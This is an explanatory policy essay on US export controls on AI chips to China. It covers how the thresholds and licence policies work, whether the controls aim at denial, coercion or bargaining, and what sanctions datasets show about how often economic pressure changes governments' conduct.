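# Designing AI chip export controls with credible conditions for lifting them

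## What are AI chip export controls, and what would it mean to set conditions for lifting them?

AI chip export controls require companies to get their government's permission before sending the most powerful processors used in artificial intelligence to certain countries. The United States has applied such controls to China since October 2022. They cover the chips, the specialised memory used with them and much of the machinery that makes both. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the controls. It has revised them repeatedly, but none of the revisions set out what the Chinese government would have to do for the controls to end.

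### Why the chips matter

An AI model is in essence a very large table of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly as data passes through the model. Running the trained model repeats much of the same arithmetic for every answer. Most of that arithmetic can run in parallel, so developers spread it over thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips in a data centre. A developer with weaker chips can partly compensate by buying more of them, but this takes more money and electricity, and the chips spend more time exchanging data.

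A fast processor also sits idle if data reaches it slowly, a problem engineers call the memory wall. High-bandwidth memory eases this problem by stacking layers of memory close to the processor. That raised the flow of data from about 25 gigabytes to 3.35 terabytes per second, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

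Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory and machines they require. Nvidia, an American firm, designs the chips that supply most of the world's AI computing power, according to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world total in May 2026 was equivalent to around 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia owns no chip factories and relies mainly on TSMC in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States shared the whole market for high-bandwidth memory in 2023. The most advanced chips also require lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands knows how to build.

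The United States can close off only part of the supply by itself and needs a few other governments to help close off the rest. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* quotes an American official who conceded after October 2022 that unilateral controls "will lose effectiveness over time" unless other countries joined. Japan and the Netherlands have since restricted exports of some of their own chip-making tools.

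### How a chip control works

A company that wants to ship processors to Shanghai first checks the Commerce Control List, the list of goods with both civilian and military uses that BIS keeps under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Advanced AI chips have their own entry, and whether a chip falls under it depends mainly on its total processing performance. This is roughly the trillions of operations the chip performs each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is about 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above the threshold.

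A second number, performance density, is the first divided by the area of the chip. BIS added it in 2023 because buyers could otherwise order a larger number of smaller chips that together matched a restricted one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) sorted data-centre chips like this:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | What a seller to China needed |
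|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | a licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | advance notice to BIS, and no objection within 25 days |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice to BIS, and no objection within 25 days |

Whether chips that need a licence can be exported depends on the review policy, the standard by which BIS and other agencies judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies start from the position that they will refuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) cites lawyers who describe this as "effectively barring" the export. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. The 2023 rule also set a presumption of approval for most sales to countries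 that concerned BIS only as possible routes for chips to reach China. An exporter could therefore need a licence to sell the same chip to two countries, but have a realistic chance of getting one for only one of them.

The review policy can therefore change substantially while the threshold stays the same. In January 2026 BIS moved a class of chips that includes Nvidia's H200, a more powerful processor than the A100, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a licence for the H200 but were more likely to get one.

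Other controls apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign organisations that US officials judge to be involved in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy interests, and anyone who wants to send them controlled goods must apply for a licence. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, is the best-known name on it. Listing is precise, but it misses any firm or subsidiary that BIS has not named. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, a business that Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, which went back to working with American suppliers. A listed firm stays on the list until a committee of officials removes it.

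A chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer may never enter the United States, but the foreign direct product rule can still bring it under US export controls. The rule covers certain foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from equipment that is. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied it to Huawei's suppliers in 2020 and to advanced computing chips in general in 2022. BIS guidance (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) confirms that the licence requirement also covers any buyer that is headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the buyer itself operates.

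### The sequence since 2022

The October 2022 rule covered chips that met thresholds for both processing performance and the speed of data exchange with other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia cut the exchange speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the resulting chips in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023, BIS replaced the speed test with one for performance density and extended the licence requirement to dozens of countries through which chips might reach China. In December 2024, it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chip-making tools, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 then sorted countries into three tiers. It exempted 18 partner countries from licensing, capped total computing power for most of the world, and set a presumption of denial for a group including China and Russia. The new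 Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this framework, but BIS formally removed most of it only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Meanwhile, the US allowed sales of some Nvidia chips to China again in 2025 and 2026, but in November 2026 it introduced new limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad.

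### Sanctions, and what ends them

A sanction is a government's restriction on economic dealings with another country, or with people and firms in it, for a political purpose. Scholars call the government that imposes it the sender, and the government whose conduct or capability it is aimed at the target. A sender can restrict trade for denial or for coercion. Denial limits what the target can do, whatever the target decides. In coercion, the sender restricts trade, or threatens to, and hopes that the target will change a decision rather than go without the trade.

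Relief is any easing of a restriction, from granting a single licence to full repeal. Conditions for lifting are published statements of what the target, the government under restriction, must do to get relief. An assurance is a promise by the sender, the government imposing the restriction, that it will end the restriction and not reimpose it if the target complies. Coercion requires an assurance as much as pressure, because a government that expects to remain under restriction whatever it does sees nothing to gain by complying.

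By these definitions the chip controls are a kind of sanction, because the United States is restricting trade with a particular country for political reasons. American law nevertheless keeps the two separate and gives financial sanctions to the Treasury. Other sanctions usually respond to something the target did, such as an invasion or a nuclear test, whereas chip controls are based on what a chip can do. When a sanction responds to an action, the remedy is fairly easy to guess even if nobody has written it down, such as withdrawing the troops or stopping the tests.

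The licence requirement for AI chips is in a regulation whose stated purpose, according to eCFR's *Regional stability*, is "to maintain regional stability", a goal that no single Chinese act would achieve. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has published longer explanations that mention conduct, including China's military modernisation and its surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, but it has not tied lifting the controls to an end to any of this. When a member of the public urged BIS in 2023 to review the controls regularly, it agreed, and described the purpose as finding out whether updates were needed "to make those controls more effective". Such a review could loosen a threshold that technology had overtaken, but it would not test anything the Chinese government had done.

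Controls can still be eased, as when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in the BIS announcement that the reason was that "export controls should evolve with changes in technology". *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the BIS rule that made the change, sets many conditions on exports. An exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The buyer must screen the people who will use them remotely.

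These are conditions for granting a licence, which are easy to confuse with conditions for lifting the controls. They bind Nvidia and its customers, so a change in the Chinese government's military policy is neither necessary nor sufficient to meet them.

Two invented rules show what is missing. Here is Rule A:

> No one may send a chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more to Country X without a licence. Officials will deny applications by default.

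Rule B has the same two sentences and then a third:

> The licence requirement ends once inspectors accepted by both governments have certified for twelve months in a row that Country X's nuclear weapons laboratories use no such chips.

Rule A gives the leaders of Country X no decision to make about their laboratories. Their sensible response is to stockpile chips, smuggle them and pay for their own factories. The rule may still keep chips from the laboratories, whatever their government thinks, and that could be enough for a sender interested only in denial. The leaders might also offer a concession to get the rule lifted, but they would have to guess what the sender would accept, and the sender could demand more after they had conceded.

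Under Rule B, Country X's leaders can compare what the chips are worth to the country's companies with what the laboratories would lose, and those companies have something definite to lobby for. Rule B is harder for the sender to carry out, though. If Country X complies, the sender has to let powerful chips flow to the rest of the country's economy, including to users it dislikes but left out of the condition. The inspectors need access to places that governments seldom open to foreigners. The rule's last sentence also works only if the leaders believe it. If they expect the sender to respond to a clean inspection by imposing a new rule on other grounds, they will treat Rule B as they would have treated Rule A.

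The chip controls the United States has written since 2022 all follow the pattern of Rule A. If they are meant to change the Chinese government's behavior, do they need something like Rule B's last sentence? And could an American government write one that China would believe?

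## Are the controls meant to change China's conduct or to limit its capability?

Whether the chip controls need a sentence about how they end depends on which of three main aims the United States has. It may want to deny China computing power. It may want to coerce the Chinese government, for instance to make it stop using AI chips to design nuclear weapons. Or it may want to trade the controls for a concession on another subject, such as exports of rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. Bargaining of this kind is strictly a form of coercion, because it also aims to change a decision in Beijing. But that decision is unrelated to why the United States restricted the chips, and this affects when the restriction should end.

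### The purposes on record

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the October 2022 rule largely by citing China's conduct. It wrote that the Chinese government was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights". China could, it seems, address these grievances in principle, but BIS described the aim as limiting China's "ability to obtain advanced computing chips" and to develop AI for such uses.

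BIS also said narrower controls had fallen short because outsiders struggle to tell which goods will end up in weapons. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian research, commerce and the defence industry. On that reasoning, a Chinese promise to keep chips out of weapons laboratories would be worth little. BIS did name one event that would lead it to replace its new chip control. It would switch to a shared version if one of the groups of countries that coordinate export controls adopted the restriction, but that decision was up to America's partners, and China could not bring it about by changing its conduct.

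Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had set out a broader aim in a speech, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). The United States had previously followed what Sullivan called a "sliding scale", trying to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. For advanced processors and memory, he said, it must now "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, called the speech "a transformational document" in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*. Under the earlier aim, the government could tell when it had succeeded and could let China buy better chips as China's own improved, but the new aim sets no point at which the lead is large enough.

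Sullivan also praised the technology restrictions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He called export controls a potential "new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. But coercion also requires a demand, and Sullivan demanded nothing of China in the speech.

Officials of the second Trump administration have been much more willing to talk about trading controls for concessions. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that once China delivered rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures", as Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu (2025) reported in *Lutnick says US China trade truce deals imminent*. In July the administration agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip" in the trade talks. A month earlier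 he had told Congress that the agreement with China was not a "quid pro quo", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

Lutnick gave two reasons for the H20 sales on CNBC on 15 July. One was a promise to China in what he called "the magnets deal" (NTD, *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks*, 2025). The other was to sell China enough that its developers would "get addicted to the American technology stack", while holding back the three best grades of chip (Rabello, *Lutnick: Seeking to Get China Developers 'Addicted' to US Stack*, 2025). This second reason is about capability, since a country that can rely on Nvidia has less need to pay for its own industry. It amounts to a return to the sliding scale. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* points out that this approach conflicts with China's determination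 to stop depending on American technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security then wrote the sliding scale into regulation. When it opened case-by-case review to the H200 in January 2026, it set the upper limit at a total processing performance of 21,000, more than four times the main threshold of 4,800. It wrote that the attached conditions should keep China's advanced computing from exceeding the "capabilities or supply capacity" of the United States, which is a much more modest goal than staying as far ahead as possible.

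In November 2026 the administration moved back towards denial by limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can rent in foreign data centres. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Its purpose was to stop companies getting round the existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale". In the view of lawyers at Morrison Foerster, the controls have moved fairly steadily since 2022, despite the reversals, towards limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, both civilian and military.

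### What would count as success

Controls meant to limit China's capability succeed if they leave the Chinese military and Chinese AI developers with less computing power than they would otherwise have, whether or not the Chinese government agrees to anything. The controls should end when they no longer have this effect, or when the harm they do to the United States outweighs the benefit. Both conditions depend on technology and markets, so making demands of Beijing does not help limit China's capability. It may make the controls less effective if China can meet the demands and then buy the chips.

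A control meant to coerce succeeds only if Beijing changes its conduct, and it should end when that happens. Publishing the conditions helps because Beijing then knows what it has to do. China might make commitments on some subjects. In November 2026 Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A commitment like that, along with some way of checking it, might be a condition for lifting a coercive chip control. No BIS rule makes chip sales depend on such a commitment, and none of the officials quoted above offered chips in return for a change in China's military or surveillance practices.

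A control used for bargaining has succeeded when China gives up something worth more to the United States than the control was. The two governments need clear terms, but they can keep them private and may prefer to. Published terms are hard to toughen later, and they expose officials to the charge of selling national security. Critics made that charge in August 2025, when the administration granted Nvidia and AMD export licences in return for a share of the proceeds. Bessent answered that the H20 raised no national security issue, so the United States could negotiate over it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Bessent Nvidia AMD Chip Arrangement Could Be Beta Test* (2025).

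Bargaining also gives a government a reason to impose more restrictions, because it can get something for lifting them. In 2025 the United States restricted exports of chip-design software to China and then lifted the restriction, apparently as part of the same trade talks, as described in The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table*.

### Does denial need an exit?

If the controls are meant to limit China's capability, there is a strong argument that conditions for lifting them are irrelevant. The controls work by keeping chips from certain users, and they do this equally well whether Beijing is defiant or conciliatory. Offering to lift them means offering China the chips the United States wants to withhold.

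The exchange would also be harder for the United States to reverse than for China. Suppose the United States lifts the controls in return for inspections at weapons laboratories. Chinese firms buy a million chips, and a year later the government expels the inspectors. The United States can stop the next shipment, but the million chips will keep running for years, and China will keep any AI models it has trained on them. Even if a government sincerely promises to use its chips only for purposes such as drug discovery, it will still have them if it later changes its mind.

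The speed of AI progress strengthens this argument. Some advocates of tight controls, including the AI company Anthropic, think AI systems may soon build their own successors without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, they argue that the United States has a limited time to use its lead in computing power. If that time is only months, a condition that takes a year of inspections to satisfy is of little use.

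The same advocates argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. This argument seems to me to favor using the controls to change China's conduct, or at least to leave room for a deal.

If the worry is that China would race ahead while American laboratories held back, the United States should be willing to make concessions in exchange for a Chinese commitment to hold back as well, provided inspectors could verify it.

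Denial also needs a rule for when to stop. A limit that covered only the best chips of 2022 will eventually cover ordinary ones, and Chinese factories may come to mass-produce equivalents. After that, the control mainly shuts American firms out of a market. Critics argued in 2022 that the damage would start much sooner. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* summarises their reasoning that Chinese chip designers had too few customers to catch up with Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips were better, and that the controls would send them those customers.

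This is a good reason for BIS to publish technical criteria, such as a commitment to raise a threshold once Chinese firms sell an equivalent chip in volume. Lutnick's aim of staying one step ahead of what China can build is roughly a rule of this kind. But the same reason does not show that denial needs conditions for lifting, because such a rule can give a denial control a sensible stopping point without requiring the Chinese government to change its conduct.

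Another objection is that if nothing Beijing does could end the controls, its leaders may decide that the United States wants to hold the whole country back, even if BIS cites missiles and surveillance as its reasons. They would then have more reason to subsidise domestic chips and to retaliate. China's foreign ministry called the November 2026 rule a typical example of economic coercion, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*, although BIS had presented it as closing a loophole. But a spokesman's complaint is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Rhodium Group also describes Beijing as trying to do without American chips in order to become self-reliant, so published conditions for lifting the controls might have changed its plans only a little.

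The conflict between denial and bargaining is easier to document. A government can bargain with a control only if it is willing to allow sales, and each sale reduces what the control denies. Officials can try to avoid this conflict by withholding the best chips and trading the rest, as Bessent did with the H20. But if the H20 really raised no security issue, there was little security reason to restrict it, and if it did raise one, the trade carried a security risk that he left out. The chip on offer also changed from the H20 in the summer of 2025 to the far more powerful H200 by January 2026, so Beijing could reasonably conclude that waiting would bring better offers.

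By May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200-class chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had requested. These figures come from a House committee, as reported in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. The figures don't show how many chips were delivered, and Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by November. Still, the approvals are hard to reconcile with the fear in the 2022 rule that civilian technology would reach the military.

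Bargaining can also slow enforcement. Trump told Lutnick three times to pursue further chip restrictions, and Lutnick objected that they would start a trade war, according to a Washington Post report cited by The Jerusalem Post. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

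### Trading or enforcing: Rhodium Group's estimates

In December 2026 Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds of Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated how far each approach would preserve the American lead. They compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. In their transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese firms rent American computing power, but channels the business through the large American cloud companies. In their enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress clamp down on remote access and smuggling and roll back the H200 licences. The results for 2030 depend on how well China manages to expand its own chip production:

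| Scenario | US lead in 2027 | US lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | US lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

On these estimates, enforcement preserves a larger lead in every column, as a denial policy should. How much enforcement adds to the lead by 2030 depends heavily on how well Chinese factories do. The lead is 17 times with enforcement rather than 5 if they do badly, and 5 times rather than 3 if they do well.

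The transactional scenario with slow Chinese production and the enforcement scenario with fast production both end with a fivefold American lead, so the disagreement over "addiction" matters. If American sales slow China's own industry and controls speed it up, as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, has argued along these lines, trading could leave the United States with as large a lead in computing power by 2030 as enforcement would. If China builds its industry at the same pace either way, enforcement is clearly better for denial. Even on Huang's view, trading would leave a smaller lead in 2027, which is the date to worry about if self-improving AI is close.

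Goujon and Reynolds consider closing off smuggling and unregulated remote access a prerequisite for both denial and bargaining. Bargaining requires it because China has little reason to make concessions for computing power it can already get through those channels. Their figures cover what a deal could give up in computing power but not the value of anything China might concede in return, so they can't be used to judge whether the deal would be worthwhile.

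They think the most likely outcome is an inconsistent course between the two scenarios. Fear of Chinese retaliation and technology executives' shifting influence in the White House would keep the United States from committing to either approach, while Beijing kept building its own chips. Chinese leaders would then see the controls loosen and tighten for reasons largely unrelated to their own conduct, and they would have no clear offer to accept.

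## How often does economic pressure change what governments do?

A clear offer would be of little use if governments rarely give way under economic pressure. Since the early 1980s, researchers have estimated how often they do, and the estimates range from about one case in twenty to more than half. They differ mostly because researchers count different things as sanctions and as successes.

### Four datasets

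The oldest of the four main datasets began in 1982 at a research institute in Washington. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to a threat of sanctions against Ecuador after a coup. It defines a case as a government's deliberate withdrawal, or threatened withdrawal, of "customary trade or financial relations" in pursuit of a foreign policy goal.

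*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* counts about a third of its cases as successes. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. A case is a success if the two scores multiply to 9 or more. Since 4 × 2 is only 8, a case needs at least a 3 on both scales. A partial victory to which sanctions made a modest contribution therefore counts as a success, but a complete victory that owed little to them counts as a failure.

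The second dataset is Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes its expanded version, which has 1,412 cases. In 567 the sender only threatened sanctions, and in the other 845 it imposed them. Nearly half of the cases are disputes purely about trade, which Hufbauer and colleagues leave out, so the dataset covers quarrels over import rules as well as attempts to stop nuclear programmes. Seventy-one cases are American threats against countries that had joined the International Criminal Court, made to get Americans exempted from prosecution.

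Morgan and colleagues measure success in three ways. They also calculate each rate twice, because 388 cases were still going on or had an outcome that the coders could not establish:

| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 cases | Share of the 1,024 cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target gives in, wholly or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| The target gives in, or the two sides negotiate a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
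| The sender does better out of the result than the target, in the coders' judgement | 454 | 32% | 44% |

Counting settlements as successes raises the rate from 27 to 56 percent for the same events. This broader definition is lenient, since the sender usually gives something up in a settlement too. But a government that wanted to trade chip sales for a Chinese commitment would be seeking a settlement, so the broader definition may be the right one for that purpose.

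The third and largest collection is the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose fourth release has 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024, in *Economic Sanctions*). Each case is a decision to impose sanctions. The compilers use official government statements to classify each case as a total success, partial success, negotiated settlement, failure or still in place.

Felbermayr and colleagues report these outcomes by goal. The most common goal is the defence of human rights, with 455 cases. About 40 percent of these ended in total or partial success, 5 percent in a settlement and 15 percent in failure, and 40 percent are still in place. Excluding the unfinished cases raises the success rate to about two-thirds. That is probably too high, because sanctions that achieve nothing can stay in place for decades and so be excluded. A government that wants to end an old sanction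 also has a reason to declare that it worked, and Felbermayr and colleagues advise caution about such declarations.

The fourth dataset, Weber and Schneider's EUSANCT, is narrower. It focuses on sanctions that the European Union, the United Nations and the United States threatened or imposed after the Cold War. The Global Sanctions Data Base now incorporates EUSANCT, TIES and the Hufbauer cases. The four datasets therefore overlap a good deal, and when they agree, it is partly because they describe the same events.

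*When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports an academic consensus that sanctions lead to "some meaningful behavioral change" in about 40 percent of cases, which is a fair summary of the literature.

### Forty successes or five?

The best-known criticism of these figures comes from the political scientist Robert Pape, who re-examined the second edition of the Hufbauer study in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997). That edition claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and Pape accepted five of the 40.

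Pape set three tests. The target must have conceded a significant part of what the sender demanded. The sender must have threatened or imposed the sanctions before the target changed course. And no other explanation for the change, such as an invasion, could be more credible. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the 40 cases and that in eight more the target had made no real concession. Another six were commercial disputes, mostly about compensation for property that governments had seized, and three were too unclear to judge. He also removed 30 entries from the total, including duplicates and cases of economic disruption in wartime. That left 5 successes in 85 cases, or 6 percent.

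One of the disputed cases involved an export control on a sensitive technology. In 1976 the United States restricted shipments of nuclear fuel to Taiwan to get it to stop reprocessing spent fuel, which yields plutonium that can be used in weapons. The restriction cost Taiwan about 0.1 percent of its gross national product (GNP). According to Hufbauer and colleagues, Taiwan was a friendly country that yielded to mild pressure and gave up building a reprocessing plant. Since they scored the case as a success, they must have given it at least a 3 for the result and a 3 for the contribution of sanctions, for a product of 9 or more.

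The case fails Pape's first test. By his account, Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing but carried on, so the sanctions produced no concession. If he is right about the facts, the case would fail on the Hufbauer scale too. The result would score at most 2, and even with the maximum score of 4 for the contribution of sanctions, the product would be 2 × 4 = 8.

The United States and Canada put similar pressure on South Korea at about the same time, and South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. Both sides of the dispute count that case as a success. Outsiders can see whether a government has cancelled a purchase much more easily than they can see what its laboratories are doing.

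In the 18 cases that Pape attributes to force, the two sides mostly agree that the sender got its way but disagree about why. For example, in November 1956 Britain and France invaded Egypt, and the United States refused Britain the dollar credits it needed to buy oil. Both countries quickly accepted a ceasefire. Hufbauer and colleagues credit the financial pressure, whereas Pape credits a Soviet threat of nuclear attack. His main evidence is a secret telegram to President Eisenhower in which Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, attributed the decision to the danger of a major war and did not mention money. This evidence seems weaker than Pape suggests, because Eisenhower had applied the financial pressure and Eden had little reason to tell him that it had worked.

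Kimberly Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, replied in 1998 that Pape had got his result by redefining sanctions and changing the standard for success (reported in Early and Cilizoglu, 2020, *Economic Sanctions in Flux*). The Hufbauer team has defended its standard in the online journal Cato Unbound, arguing that total victory is rare in diplomacy and that partly achieved goals should count. The team does not always credit sanctions when the sender also used force. The third edition of its study scores the sanctions on Panama in the late 1980s as a failure because military action far outweighed their effect.

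Elliott's point about definitions is largely correct. Accepting Pape's finding that eight of the targets made no real concession, but keeping the rest of the original scoring, leaves 32 successes in 115 cases, or 28 percent. The rest of the fall to 6 percent comes from Pape's stricter rules about what caused a concession and what counts as a sanction.

Those rules suit Pape's question of how much sanctions can achieve on their own. The United States could combine chip controls with diplomacy and other kinds of pressure, so here it is enough to know whether economic pressure helps. But Pape's insistence on checking what the target did, rather than what it promised, matters a great deal for chip controls, because China could make a false promise about military uses of AI and end up with both the chips and the weapons.

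### Why the hardest cases end up as sanctions

Datasets that focus on imposed sanctions probably understate the effect of economic pressure. Suppose a country threatens 100 governments with sanctions. Forty would rather change their policies than be sanctioned, and the other 60 would rather be sanctioned. If all 100 can foresee the sanctions and their effects, the 40 give in as soon as they are threatened. The country then sanctions the other 60, and none of them changes its policy. The success rate of imposed sanctions is zero, even though threatening and imposing sanctions changed the policies of 40 governments.

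Researchers call this a selection effect, because the outcome of the threat determines which cases become sanctions. Real governments misjudge one another, and some that would give in under sanctions hold out at first in case the sender is bluffing. Imposed sanctions should therefore work less often than threats, but still some of the time.

The TIES figures fit this expectation. Under the broader definition, threats alone succeeded in 262 of 567 cases (46 percent), while sanctions that were imposed succeeded in 314 of 845 (37 percent). Both rates count unknown outcomes as failures. The threat-only cases also include many half-hearted threats, because Morgan and colleagues close a case when the sender has not mentioned its threat for a year.

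The TIES success rate rises from 27 to 41 percent when settlements are counted, whether the two sides reached them before or after sanctions began. The 27 percent already includes targets that gave in to a threat. Early and Cilizoglu make the effect of timing look larger by attributing the rise to settlements reached before any sanctions. A difference of about nine percentage points can be attributed to timing, and some of that may reflect the kinds of dispute in which governments only make threats. Early and Cilizoglu's survey also mentions work by Morgan that found little evidence that senders and targets watch each other as closely as the theory assumes.

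No dataset can include the governments that decided against a nuclear programme or a war because they expected sanctions. Felbermayr and colleagues argue that this deterrent effect helps explain why governments keep using sanctions even though they so often fail. A sanction that doesn't change its target's behaviour can still make the next threat more believable.

The chip controls don't fit this pattern well. One can usually infer that a government under sanctions has refused a demand, but the United States imposed the October 2022 controls without first asking China to do anything to avoid them. China's leaders have not shown that they would refuse a deal, so the selection effect is no reason to count China among the hard cases, though there are other reasons to do so.

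### What tends to go with success

Economic pressure may work more often when the demand is small. In the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer and colleagues count 22 successes in 43 cases where the sender wanted a modest change, such as the release of a few prisoners. That is about half, compared with a third of all cases. But this finding depends on how one sorts the cases. In the second edition, modest demands succeeded in 17 of 51 cases, which was no better than average.

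The third edition also compares successful and failed cases on a number of other measures:

| Measure | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost to the target, as a share of GNP (without Iraq) | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Earlier relations, from 1 (hostile) to 3 (friendly), modest demands only | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Target's political system, from 1 (autocracy) to 3 (democracy), modest demands only | 2.2 | 1.7 |
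| Target's economic health and stability, from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Other countries' cooperation with the sender, from 1 (none) to 4 (significant) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Share of cases in which another country came to the target's aid | 11% | 23% |

Most of these differences are small, and each compares simple averages without accounting for the other factors. The cost to the target stands out because it is twice as high in the successes. Pape used his recoded cases to test whether sanctions that cost the target more succeed more often. When he counted unclear cases as successes, sanctions worked in 2 of the 8 cases where they cost the target at least 4.6 percent of its GNP, and in 5 of the 77 where they cost less. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. Iraq did not give in even though it lost 48 percent of its GNP in the 1990s.

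Datasets differ on whether sanctions work better with allies. In TIES, the target gave in to 51 percent of multilateral efforts and 31 percent of unilateral ones, excluding cases with unknown outcomes. Hufbauer and colleagues find no overall difference in international cooperation between successes and failures. A likely explanation is that senders look for allies mainly when they want something difficult. Among attempts to win major policy changes, for example, the average cooperation score was 2.5 in successes and 1.8 in failures. Early and Cilizoglu cite a study that tested earlier findings under different statistical models. It found that only the cost to the target and the involvement of international organisations were consistently linked with success.

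A chip control meant to coerce China would fall in the less successful group in most of these comparisons. The demands that would matter most to the United States, on nuclear weapons and military AI, are far from modest. China is a rival and an autocracy, and Hufbauer and colleagues gave it their top rating for strength and stability even at the time of the Tiananmen Square massacre in 1989. They warn senders not to expect the usual results against "very large targets that are strong, stable, hostile, and autocratic". Their data also contain few contests between near equals, because senders are almost always far larger than their targets.

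The cost is harder to judge. China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so a 3.3 percent loss would be about $660 billion. Going without American chips probably does not cost China that much today, although it might if AI came to drive a large part of economic growth. But a higher cost would not necessarily make Beijing more willing to give in. As Felbermayr and colleagues point out, the cost matters relative to what is at stake for the target. If AI becomes that valuable, Beijing will also put a higher value on the military uses it would have to give up.

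The United States does have an unusual advantage with chip controls, because no country friendly to China can supply it with advanced chips. Targets often avoid the worst effects of a sanction by finding another supplier or customer. After most European buyers stopped taking Russian oil, for instance, China and India came to buy about three-quarters of Russia's crude exports. Without another chip supplier, China's main alternatives are smuggling, renting computing power abroad and building its own industry.

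Nobody can turn these averages into a precise probability for China. As a rough guide, the second edition of the Hufbauer study lists 5 successes in 20 attempts at major policy change, and Pape's overall success rate is 6 percent. A reasonable starting point seems to be about one chance in ten for a demand that touches China's core military programmes, and one in three for a narrow demand that Beijing could meet with little sacrifice.

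### How the datasets treat export controls

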